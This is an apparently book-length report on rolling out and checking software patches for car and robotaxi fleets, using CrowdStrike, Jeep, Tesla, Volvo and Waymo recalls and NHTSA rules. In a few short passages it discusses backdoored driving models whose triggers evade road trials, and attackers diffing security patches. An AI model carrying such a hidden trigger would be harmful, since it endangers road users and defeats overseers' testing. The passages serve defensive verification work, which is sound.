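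Before installing, each car should check that it is parked, has enough charge to finish, and has an undamaged copy of the old version to restart from. If one installation in 10,000 left a car unable to start, a release to 2 million cars would strand 200 of them. A robotaxi company should update only part of its fleet in each city at a time, because a car can't carry passengers or move out of the way during an installation.

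### When a faster release is safer

The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a bad patch harms someone once per 10,000 vehicle-days. The chance of at least one harm in a trial of $n$ vehicle-days is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n \approx 1-e^{-n/10{,}000}.$$

A trial on 1,000 cars for one day would have only about a 10% chance of revealing that the patch is bad. With 10,000 cars for three days, the chance is about 95%. Sending the bad patch to all 2 million cars at once would cause about 200 harms in a day.

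But waiting also causes harm. If the original compromise harms one person per million vehicle-days, a fleet of 2 million cars harms about two people a day, or six during a three-day trial.

To compare the two, let $c$ be the number of harms per vehicle-day from the compromise and $b$ the number from a bad patch. The fleet has $N$ cars and the trial lasts $T$ days. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the patch is bad, $d$ the chance that the trial exposes a bad patch, and $D$ the number of days a bad patch would stay on the whole fleet before the maker could reverse it. Waiting costs about $cNT$ harms and prevents about $\pi d b N D$. Releasing at once is safer when

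$$c > \frac{\pi\, d\, b\, D}{T}.$$

If a patch has a 10% chance of being bad and would take one day to reverse, the right-hand side is $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.0001 \times 1/3$, or about one harm per 316,000 vehicle-days. The maker should skip the trial only if the compromise causes harm at a higher rate than that.

The same formula gives the chance of a bad patch above which the three-day trial is worth its cost:

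| How often the compromise harms someone | Harms during the trial | The trial is worthwhile if the chance of a bad patch exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Once per 10 million vehicle-days | 0.6 | 0.3% |
| Once per million | 6 | 3% |
| Once per 100,000 | 60 | 32% |
| Once per 10,000 | 600 | Never worthwhile |

A maker can estimate the chance of a bad patch from its own record. If it had to withdraw 2 of its last 40 releases, 5% is a reasonable starting estimate, perhaps higher for a patch written in a hurry. Restricting the cars well in the meantime lowers $c$, which allows a longer trial.

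Over the same three days, a bad patch would cause less harm on average if the maker patched a larger group each day. Suppose the maker patches 1,000 cars on the first day, 10,000 on the second and 100,000 on the third, and halts at the end of any day with a harm. A bad patch would cause about 4 harms on average before the halt. If the maker kept the group at 10,000 cars on all three days, the average would be about 11, because the patch would have a 5% chance of reaching the whole fleet and causing 200 harms.

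This advantage disappears if the reports are late and the maker doesn't wait for them. With a one-day delay, the growing plan would cause about 77 harms on average, because the maker would often release the patch to everyone before receiving reports about the 100,000 cars. Waiting one more day would add two harms from the compromise. Real delays can be much longer. Volvo received the first report of its brake fault 18 days after it released the software, and needed another 29 days to reproduce the fault.

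Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, studied a similar trade-off for models that make predictions from a changing stream of data. Each retrained model had to pass a two-stage trial before it fully replaced the old one. When retraining counted as no worse than a single wrong prediction, removing the trial, and with it the possibility of rollback, improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. The study counted every wrong prediction the same, so the result doesn't carry over directly to crashes, but it suggests that a trial can do more harm than it prevents. The system also separated checks that need the correct answer, which may arrive late, from checks on the incoming data, which can run at once. A fleet's maker can do the same by acting on slow responses or failed sensors within minutes while it waits for crash reports.

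The calculation can fail badly in an attack. Like other road tests, a trial can't rule out a backdoor whose trigger doesn't appear on the road during the trial, though it can reveal new faults. If the patch closes a security hole, an attacker who gets a copy can compare it with the old software, find the hole and use it against cars that haven't been patched yet. The value of $c$ could then jump on the day the rollout starts. The maker should do as much of the trial as it can on its own cars, and move quickly once other people have the patch.

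### Checking the results every day

Engineers will want to check the results each day, but each check is another chance for random variation to make a good patch look bad. If they run an ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate ten times as the data accumulate, they will halt a good patch about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests avoid this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed one of the best known, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. Engineers choose a type of event, the rate $r_0$ they expect from a good patch, and the higher rate $r_1$ that would make the patch unacceptable. If $k$ events have occurred in $n$ vehicle-days, and events occur independently, they calculate

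$$R = \left(\frac{r_1}{r_0}\right)^{k} e^{-(r_1-r_0)\,n},$$

which is how much more likely those results are with the bad patch than with the good one. They halt the rollout if $R$ reaches 20, widen it if $R$ falls to 1/20, and otherwise keep collecting data. With a good patch, the chance that $R$ ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often they look.

If harms occur once per million vehicle-days with a good patch and once per 10,000 with a bad one, a single harm multiplies $R$ by 100. One harm in the first 16,000 vehicle-days is therefore enough to halt the rollout. If there are no harms, $R$ falls to 1/20 after about 30,000 vehicle-days, the same number as in the three-day trial on 10,000 cars.

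Counting more common events shows sooner whether a patch is bad. Suppose cars brake hard once per 100 vehicle-days with a good patch and twice as often with a bad one. In one day, 1,000 cars would have about 10 hard stops with the good patch and 20 with the bad one. Ten stops give $R = 2^{10}e^{-10} \approx 0.05$, and 20 give $R = 2^{20}e^{-10} \approx 48$. The small trial that had a 10% chance of recording a harm is therefore usually large enough to distinguish the two patches within a day.

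The event being monitored has to be relevant to the fault, though. Hard braking, for example, should increase somewhat after a patch that teaches cars to stop for school buses, but Volvo's brake fault would not have caused any. Volvo knew of three related accidents by late June, according to its updated filing with NHTSA. If all three involved the recalled US cars, that is roughly one per 180,000 vehicle-days between the release and the recall, or more often if many cars installed the software late. At that rate, a three-day trial on 10,000 vulnerable cars would have had only about a 15% chance of including an accident. Logging each time a driver pressed the brake pedal and no brake pressure followed could have exposed the fault much earlier.

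Small fleets need more time to collect enough vehicle-days. A company with 3,871 robotaxis, the number in Waymo's freeway recall, would take almost eight days to reach 30,000 even if it patched every car at once. Robotaxis drive far more each day than private cars, so miles or hours are a better measure for them than vehicle-days.

### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The best-documented failure to stage an update comes from office computers. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and receives frequent content files describing new signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company released a content file that crashed the computers using it (CrowdStrike, 2024). The file reached machines that were online between then and 05:27 UTC and had a recent version of the software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content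 Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Over the 78 minutes, that averages about 109,000 devices per minute.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the crash to a mismatch between the format for this kind of content, which had 21 fields, and the software on the computer, which supplied only 20 values. Earlier files accepted anything in field 21, so the software never tried to read the missing value. The new file required a specific value there, so the software read past the end of its list and Windows crashed.

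Several checks missed this fault. The 12 automated test cases all accepted anything in field 21. A separate program that validated content files was written as if the software would supply 21 values. Several earlier files of the same kind had worked on customers' computers, which made the format look safe, but none of them had used the faulty part.

CrowdStrike had not released this content in stages. Releasing it to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because an affected computer crashed the next time Windows sent it a common type of internal message. A few hundred varied machines and a short wait should have been enough. CrowdStrike has since added a test group, a series of larger groups with a waiting period after each, and a way for customers to choose when and where they receive new content.

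Recovery took much longer than the release. GeekWire reported that CrowdStrike's fix was to start each computer in a limited "safe mode" and delete the file. Staff had to do this by hand on every machine unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of computers were back online on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July, when the remaining gap was close to the normal weekly variation. A car whose updater crashes at start-up would similarly need a technician.

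CrowdStrike describes the file as configuration data rather than code. Maps, speed limits and weather settings can also make a car misbehave, so they need a staged rollout too, though carmakers may see them as harmless data and send them to the whole fleet at once. For an emergency restriction, the first stage might be 1% of the cars for ten minutes.

### The Jeep update of October 2025

Jeep released its faulty update for the plug-in hybrid Wrangler on Friday 10 October 2025. Bell (2025), in *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs*, describes it as an entertainment system update that owners accepted by pressing a pop-up message. But it could also reset the computer that controls the hybrid drive, and cars lost power on the road as a result.

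Jeep's maker, FCA US, cancelled the update after learning of the problem. On Saturday evening it began sending an automatic update to restore the previous software. To receive it, a car had to be switched on in an area with good mobile coverage for at least ten minutes. Over the weekend, some dealers did not know that the update was to blame, so they gave stranded owners little help. In its recall filing with NHTSA, FCA US described the interim correction only as a change to "the backend policy". According to the filing, it opened its formal safety investigation on 14 October, the day NHTSA called about owners' complaints. By then it had 111 customer assistance records and 69 field reports that might be related.

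A trial on 1,000 cars would very likely have caught this fault. NHTSA's 200 complaints came from a recall population of 24,238, or about one for every 120 cars in four days. At that rate, 1,000 cars would have produced about eight complaints by the Tuesday, and the other 23,000 owners would have kept working software. Recording resets of the hybrid computer would have revealed the fault sooner than waiting for complaints, but the maker would have had to monitor a part that the update was not meant to change and have staff read the results over the weekend.

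The Drive reported that rolling back the update cured the fault and was safe, because the update had not fixed anything critical. Even so, FCA US's *New Safety Recall Advanced Communication* (2025) shows that nearly two weeks after the release, dealers still could not sell the affected cars and the final remedy was not ready. If the update had patched a compromised driving model, rolling it back would have restored the compromised version.

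### Cars that stay unpatched

A full release doesn't mean that every car has the patch. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows how Tesla's Autosteer recall of 2,031,220 cars progressed:

| Date of report | Cars remedied | Share | Cars remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% | 209,254 |
| July 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% | 113,627 |
| October 2024 | 1,982,431 | 97.6% | 48,789 |
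| January 2025 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% | 37,703 |
| July 2025 | 2,002,587 | 98.6% | 28,633 |
| January 2026, for the end of 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% | 23,728 |

Progress slowed sharply after 2024. Tesla remedied only 1,858 cars in the last quarter of 2025, and at that pace the remaining 23,728 would take more than three years. Some of those cars are probably no longer on the road, although Tesla listed none of the 2 million as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe of cars built over eleven years. The figures count installations but don't show whether the remedy worked, which NHTSA has investigated separately.

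These delays can matter more than the length of the trial. In the three months between the first two reports, an average of about 160,000 cars lacked the remedy, or roughly 14 million vehicle-days in total. A three-day trial with 2 million cars waiting adds 6 million vehicle-days. A maker may therefore reduce exposure more by persuading slow owners to install the patch than by skipping the trial.

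Some cars go unrepaired for weeks even when the defect is dangerous. NHTSA warned Volvo owners that their cars could lose all braking on a downhill road, yet about 1,000 of the 11,469 cars still lacked the over-the-air fix on 15 July 2025, more than a month after the recall. Volvo's first camera remedy had reached 92.4% of cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026), and Volvo could not deliver notices to the owners of 25,416 cars. Average completion for recalls in general was lower, at 80% for cars under three years old and 56% for those aged six to ten (NHTSA, 2018). NHTSA advises against comparing completion rates across recalls, since parts shortages and other conditions differ, so these figures don't measure how much over-the-air updates help.

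Some owners have chosen not to receive updates. In November 2026 General Motors recalled more than 67,000 electric cars that could temporarily lose braking. Only owners who had opted in to over-the-air updates could get the fix remotely, and the others had to visit a dealer (Carter, 2026, *GM Recalls Over 67,000 Chevy Blazer EVs And Cadillac Lyriqs, Vistiqs*). Other cars have a broken modem, sit in a garage without a signal, or belong to someone the maker can't trace.

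The maker can ask dealers to check for the patch at every service, send owners letters, and use registration records to remove scrapped cars from the list. For cars that never connect, the maker must have built in a safeguard before the compromise, such as a signed permission that the driving model needs to switch on and that expires unless the car renews it. With a 30-day permission, a car that stays offline loses its driver assistance within a month, but the owner can still drive by hand. The permission should expire only while the car is parked. A period this long keeps driver assistance working if the maker's servers fail for a few days, but it also gives an attacker who blocks the connection up to a month before the model is disabled.

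A company that owns its robotaxis has a simpler solution. It can refuse to send out any car that has not reported the patch.

### Two versions on the same road

Some problems appear only when many cars have the patch. Suppose a patch makes each robotaxi ask remote staff for help once an hour, and each request takes three minutes. In a trial of 25 cars, the requests would occupy little more than one worker. In a fleet of 2,500, they would occupy 125, far more than the 70 or so that Waymo has on duty. Patching every car in one city with its own group of remote staff would reveal this overload before the patch reached the rest of the fleet.

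Patched cars can also affect each other. If a new rule makes a car wait longer at junctions, two patched cars might each wait for the other. This would almost never happen when only one car in 100 has the patch. Unpatched cars may also have trouble if their model learned to predict the fleet's old behaviour.

Components in the same car can also run different versions. Malomgré and Simoens, who proposed the separate safety checker described earlier, note that failures often emerge where versions differ. They recommend monitoring whether the checker's decisions shift with the version of the system it checks. Every log and crash report from the fleet should therefore include the version of each component. Otherwise, engineers may blame the patch for a fault that occurs only with an old map.

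More software versions are in use at once if a maker releases a second patch before every car has the first. By March 2026, a Volvo that needed the final camera remedy might have had the original software, the first remedy, or the version that repaired its brakes. A maker has to test the new patch as an upgrade from each version still in use, or make each car install the patches it missed in order. Installing them in order can temporarily put a car back on faulty software, so the car should stay parked until it has the last patch.

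## Checking whether the fix worked on the road

After a patch goes out, the maker has to check that every car is running it and that the dangerous behaviour has stopped. Version reports and file hashes can confirm the installation within days. Confirming that the behaviour has stopped can take months, because it was usually rare even before the patch.

A car can also have the patch installed but not running. It may not have restarted since the installation, or a setting may have left the new code switched off. Engineers can detect this by logging each time the new code changes what a car does. If a new rule for school buses has not activated once in a week of term-time driving, a week without incidents doesn't show that the rule works.

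### Waymo's school-bus update

Waymo recalled 3,067 cars over a school-bus fault, and its report to NHTSA gives an unusually full chronology. The faulty software was released on 20 August 2025 and was in wide use by mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found this through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case. Police and school districts then began issuing traffic tickets. Waymo linked 12 of them to the fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

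In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to send out a hotfix, a correction released outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall only recorded the November update, which the cars already had.

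Waymo told the Austin school district on 5 November that updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The rollout began that day and took 13 days. By 20 November the district had counted five more violations, some of which may have involved cars that had not yet received the hotfix.

Citations are too rare for a useful comparison between updated cars and those still waiting for the update. At the earlier rate, the whole fleet would have received about three during the rollout. Waymo's logs should contain far more events to compare, such as a car starting to move while a bus's lights were flashing and then stopping again.

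### Violations after the update

Austin recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. By then every car in the recall had the hotfix. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a video of the 19 December violation, which appears to show the car slowing down but not stopping while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. Education Week (2026) reported that the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own investigation on 23 January.

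In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two cars there for four hours. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed. A test of this size can easily miss a rare failure. If a car illegally passed one bus in 100, it would have a 61% chance of getting through 50 staged encounters without a mistake. A car park also lacks ordinary traffic, and the known fault appeared only when a car calculated that it was blocking a bus or another priority vehicle.

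Some of the violations probably had other causes. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had reported 19 violations by the time of the recall. Austin's count goes back to August, before the faulty release was in wide use. Atlanta's schools reported nine violations since May 2025, though Education Week does not give their dates. Hafezizadeh said some cars did not stop at all before approaching a bus, but the recall described cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too soon. A hotfix could correct one cause and leave the others in place.

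Waymo's remote staff reportedly contributed too. If a remote worker misjudges a scene when helping a car, the car could pass a school bus with flashing lights even though its software worked as designed. The maker should still count this as a failure of the service, but retraining the driving model may not prevent it. The remedy might be better staff training, a clearer camera view, or a rule that remote workers cannot override a detected stop arm.

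### NHTSA's recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) on 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether the recall remedy was adequate. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it identified in its earlier school-bus investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the hotfix. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents. It has not yet found that the remedy failed.

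The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so a majority of incidents after the fix does not mean that the rate stayed the same. There were about 9 school weeks between mid-September and 17 November 2025, and about 35 from then until the query opened. If the hotfix had done nothing and nothing else had changed, about 80% of the incidents would have come after it.

Suppose there were 20 incidents before the hotfix and 30 after. Then 60% of them came after the hotfix, even though the rate fell from 2.2 to 0.9 per school week. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real numbers, because NHTSA's summary marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

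Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, Reuters reported. If incidents also stopped at the start of March, the example's 30 incidents after the hotfix all fell within about 12 school weeks. That is 2.5 a week, slightly more than before the hotfix. The November update would then have achieved little, and the improvement would have come from something Waymo changed later. NHTSA could find the 2025 remedy inadequate even if Waymo's cars now stop for buses reliably.

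### How long without a citation is long enough

The 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. If citations occur independently at a steady rate, the rule of three applies to weeks as well as to test encounters. About 1.8 weeks (3 divided by 1.7) without a citation would then show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen below 1.7 a week.

If 1.8 weeks passed without a citation, engineers would have evidence at the 95% level that the rate had fallen, provided the cars met as many stopped buses per week as before and as many cameras were recording. This calculation assumes the earlier rate was exactly 1.7 citations a week. Allowing for chance variation in the 12 citations raises the time needed to about two weeks.

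Going 1.8 weeks without a citation would not show that the fault was gone. If the hotfix had prevented 80% of the failures, the cars would still receive a citation about every three weeks, and they would have a better than even chance of going 1.8 weeks without one. Showing that the rate had fallen by at least 90% would take about 18 comparable weeks without a citation, or half a school year. Showing that the fleet would receive no more than one citation a year would take three school years without any.

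Waymo's claim covers a much longer period, about 20 school weeks between 1 April 2026 and the opening of the query. The old rate would have produced about 34 citations in that time. If conditions were comparable, zero citations is very strong evidence that the rate fell, but it doesn't rule out a rate of about one citation every seven weeks.

Counting from the last citation also guarantees a period without citations, however short. Engineers should instead count from a date that doesn't depend on the results, such as the day the last car received an update. The choice of start date matters little for a gap of 20 weeks, but a gap of two weeks could easily be luck.

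### Comparing the cars with human drivers

In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers". Doing better than human drivers is a different standard from eliminating the fault, because a car could pass fewer buses than they do and still have a defect that the maker could remove.

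To test the claim, Waymo would need to know how often each group meets a stopped school bus. Travis Pickford, an assistant police chief for the Austin district, told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations, 24 of them to Waymo. If both totals cover the same period, Waymo received about 0.34% of them. Its cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.34% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus.

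Pickford also noted that about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive another. This comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a fleet encounters far more buses than one driver does. But a ticket corrects only one human driver, while Waymo can correct all its cars after a single violation because they run the same software.

### What else can change the count

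Austin has unusually consistent records. The district installed cameras on all 519 of its school buses in 2024, before the faulty release. Software flags possible violations, the camera company's staff filter the videos, and district police decide whether to issue a citation. Even with these records, a simple count can mislead.

Waymo was committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin by 20 November 2025, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. The total then rose from 20 on 1 December to 24 in mid-January. Ignoring the school holiday could make an uncertain improvement look convincing. Over the full 6.4 weeks, the old rate would have produced between nine and ten violations, with about a 4% chance of four or fewer. If schools closed for two of those weeks, the old rate would have produced only six or seven, with about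 a 21% chance of four or fewer.

| What changes | How it distorts the count | How to correct for it |
|---|---|---|
| Schools close | Incidents fall even if the cars drive no better | Count only school days |
| The fleet grows | Incidents rise even if each car drives no worse | Divide by encounters with stopped buses, or by miles driven during school runs |
| More buses get cameras, or the public pays more attention | Known incidents rise | Compare only buses that had cameras throughout |
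| The maker keeps cars away from buses | Incidents fall, but the fault may remain | Count failures per encounter |
| The maker acts after an unusually bad week | The next week would probably be better anyway | Compare with a longer earlier period |

The best measure is failures per encounter, with both counts taken from the cars' logs. Suppose a fleet has 10 failures in 4,000 encounters before a patch and 6 in 6,000 after it. The number of failures has fallen by 40%, but the failure rate has fallen by 60%, from 1 in 400 encounters to 1 in 1,000. Miles are a poorer substitute for encounters, because robotaxis drive many miles at night, at weekends or on roads without school buses.

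A maker's logs can have gaps too. If a car fails to detect a bus, it may record neither the encounter nor the failure. Engineers should check the logs against an independent source, such as cameras on the buses.

### Waymo's freeway construction zones

Waymo has changed its freeway driving several times since April 2026, and cars entered closed lanes again after each of the first three changes. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, and seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because of these 13 incursions.

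| When | What Waymo changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 April | Restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures and a better response to them | Seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May |
| 16–29 June | Updated the software to recognise construction zones, give them more weight and slow down in them | Eight incursions between 1 October and 6 November |
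| 6 November | Limited where cars could drive, to reduce the risk from closed lanes | Three cars entered a coned-off freeway construction site on 9 November |
| By 17 November | Stopped driverless freeway trips in all its US markets | No driverless trips in which the fault could appear |

Between the May incursions and the June update, Waymo again kept its cars off freeways. According to its filing, it began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, while press reports dated the return to July. Both can be right if the return was gradual, since some cars did not have the new software until 29 June.

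The April measures mainly addressed planned closures that the cars had failed to notice. In May, the cars got in differently, by driving between cones. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The April measures may therefore have worked for the ramps in Phoenix without helping in San Francisco. Engineers should record how each car got into a closed lane, because they can't tell from the total number of incidents whether an old failure has returned or a new one has appeared.

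Incursions also come in groups. All 13 happened on three days, with five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. If several cars followed the same road into the same closure, they repeated one mistake and were not independent tests. Treating the 13 as independent gives a rate of 2.4 a week over the 38 days, so about nine clean days would seem to show an improvement. Treating each day as one event gives about 0.55 a week, so it would take more than five clean weeks.

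*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 cars, including cars with Waymo's newer sixth-generation system. The recall lists 11 incursions in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. This is close to the earlier total of 13 in 38 days, but that doesn't mean the June update did nothing. The fleet had grown, Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and nobody has published how many closures the cars encountered in either period.

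If the cars really had no incursions between 25 June and the end of September, Waymo would have had about 14 clean weeks, enough to pass either of the tests above. The fault could then have returned because of a later software release, a new type of closure, or different roads. A maker therefore has to keep watching for a fault after declaring it fixed, and restart the count of clean weeks after any release that changes how the cars handle the situation in which the fault occurred.

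The change of 6 November failed within three days. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) calls it a software update, but *ウェイモのリコール、通行止め車線への進入11件が理由* (Shepardson) quotes Waymo's filing as describing a change to the approved area of operation. That makes it a restriction, which could work only if Waymo knew where the closed lanes were.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Besides the incidents in construction zones, a car had tried to pass police officers who were slowing freeway traffic. Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On 19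 November, Waymo filed the new freeway recall and another about manual traffic control, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, but by 30 November it still had no final remedy for them.

The recall about manual traffic control followed a collision. A Waymo car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished installing the update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall, so it could report complete installation straight away. But 13 days is a short time to judge how cars respond when another vehicle hides an officer.

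With driverless trips suspended, Waymo can test its next freeway fix only under supervision or in simulation. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that the company has continued freeway testing with trained specialists at the wheel. These specialists should take over before a car enters a closed lane, so the number of incursions could stay at zero even if the software had not improved. Waymo should count every takeover near a closure as a possible failure and replay it in simulation to see what the car would have done.

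### Tesla's Autosteer recall

Tesla's recall of December 2023 was meant to change how drivers behave, which is harder to measure than whether a car stops for a bus. NHTSA opened recall query RQ24009 into the remedy on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes, and cites both crashes after the remedy and preliminary tests of remedied cars.

Those 20 crashes are a reason to investigate, but they aren't enough to tell whether the remedy reduced the risk. That would require the number of miles that remedied cars drove with Autosteer on, and the crash rate over similar miles before the remedy. NHTSA's earlier investigation had found at least 13 crashes with one or more deaths in which foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. It covered a different period and looked at crashes in a different way, so the difference between the two totals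 doesn't measure the remedy's effect. A crash count that spans NHTSA's 2025 amendment to its reporting order may also rise or fall because companies have to report different crashes.

Tesla's completion figures also overstate how many drivers the full remedy affected. Tesla told NHTSA that part of the remedy works only if the owner turns it on, and that the driver can easily turn it off. Suppose 90% of cars have the update, half of their owners turn on the optional part, and 80% of those leave it on. Only 36% of the fleet would have the full remedy. If the full remedy halved a certain type of crash and the rest of the update had no effect, crashes of that type would fall by only 18% across the fleet.

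NHTSA also tested the cars and, in one test, found no difference in the warnings before and after the remedy. A test like this can reveal a problem sooner than crash reports, because the remedy was meant to change the warnings. But one test covers only one set of conditions, so the warnings could still have improved in others.

Tesla could check whether drivers pay more attention by measuring how long they look away from the road and how quickly they respond to a warning. Comparing cars that had the recall update with cars still waiting for it would have been easiest during the rollout, before most cars had it. Tesla has since released other updates that seem to address the same concerns but are not part of the recall. NHTSA is asking why Tesla left them out. These extra updates also make it harder to tell which update caused any later improvement.

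NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion to this query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. It closed a separate Tesla investigation into power steering after complaints fell following a software update, according to The EV Report. Drivers who lose power steering notice at once and have a reason to complain, but those who have stopped watching the road may not realize it and are unlikely to report it to the regulator.

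### After a deliberate attack

Twenty weeks without an incident would be strong evidence against a defect like the old school-bus fault, but weak evidence that engineers had removed a backdoor, because the attacker may not have used the trigger in that time.

If investigators know the trigger, engineers can repeat the trigger tests on each new version of the model. They can also search incoming recordings for the trigger and check how the cars responded. If the attacker broke in through a server or a vehicle's mobile connection, blocked attempts to use the same route are better evidence that the fix worked than a period with no recorded attempts. The maker should log all attempts on a separate system, because an attacker who still has access could delete the record of those that succeeded.

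## Who can order, approve or refuse a fix

In the United States, a carmaker can patch its whole fleet before any regulator reviews the patch. Europe and China require approval first for some updates. California lets the patch go out but can keep the cars off certain roads until the maker shows that the problem is solved. The cases below involve ordinary defects or suspected security risks, since no public case shows how regulators would handle a tampered driving model.

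### The federal recall process

US carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. If a maker decides that its cars have a safety defect, Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations gives it five working days to report it to NHTSA. Part 577 requires the maker to notify owners, normally within 60 days of the report, and the maker must fix the cars free of charge. According to NHTSA, makers must also send the agency copies of what they tell owners and dealers about a recall.

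The same duties apply to a software fix that owners receive at home. TecnoAndroid's *NHTSA punta sui richiami OTA per riparare le auto senza officina* explains that any software change meant to remove a safety risk is legally a recall, and that the maker must report the recall's progress for eight consecutive quarters.

NHTSA does not approve a patch before the maker sends it. Its recall division's work includes checking whether the remedy works and how many vehicles have received it, according to an NHTSA letter to Senator Patrick Leahy. If the remedy seems inadequate, NHTSA can open a recall query, as it has for Waymo's school-bus update and Tesla's Autosteer update. In the Tesla query, NHTSA asked how the company developed the remedy and requested data on the results, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *NHTSA requests detailed data from Tesla on effectiveness of Autopilot OTA recall*.

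NHTSA can order a recall if a maker refuses to start one, but it must first give the maker a chance to respond, and the dispute can go to court. The agency can't take a robotaxi fleet off the road by suspending a federal permit, because a car that meets federal standards doesn't need one. In an emergency, the federal government therefore depends heavily on the maker's cooperation.

### When the fix and the recall come in a different order

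The recall process suits a part that a dealer replaces after the owner receives a letter. With software, the maker has often finished the repair before it files the report, as Waymo had in its school-bus recall and Tesla had in a 2024 recall over tyre-pressure warnings. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, Tesla had fixed the problem on about 700,000 cars before the formal recall notice, but owners still got letters weeks later.

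The report is still useful after the repair. It gives the public a chronology, the maker has to name the affected versions in it, and NHTSA can compare later incidents with the date of the fix. The letters to owners matter less, because an owner whose car already has the patch has nothing to do, and Waymo owns all the cars in its recalls.

A much smaller recall shows that two regulators can respond differently to the same fix. In October 2021 a test car run by Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer, hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Small rounding errors had caused a diagnostic check to report a false location mismatch. This shut down the driving system, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code immediately. NHTSA considered this sufficient for the three vehicles in the recall, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor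 Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had withdrawn the company's permit and restored it only in late 2022, requiring a safety driver in the car.

A manufacturer can also file a recall before it has a fix, but it must then write to owners twice, once about the defect and again when the remedy is ready. In NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026), three of the manufacturers with the longest delays averaged 225, 228 and 299 days between the recall report and the notice of a final remedy. Those averages include only recalls that took more than 60 days, and most of the recalls probably involved physical parts.

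An early recall of a driving model is useful only if the maker also reduces the danger until a fix is ready. Waymo tried to do this by restricting its cars' operation around floods, and NHTSA accepted that recall without a final remedy. Federal law therefore lets a maker restrict its fleet on the first day, file the recall within the week and patch the model months later.

### NHTSA's recalls workshop

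On 5 November 2026 NHTSA held a workshop on speeding up recalls, explaining risks to owners and getting more vehicles repaired (The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026). ITHome reports that the agency oversaw almost 900 recalls in 2025, covering more than 29 million vehicles. TecnoAndroid puts typical recall completion rates at 60% to 75%. About 40% of owners give inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair.

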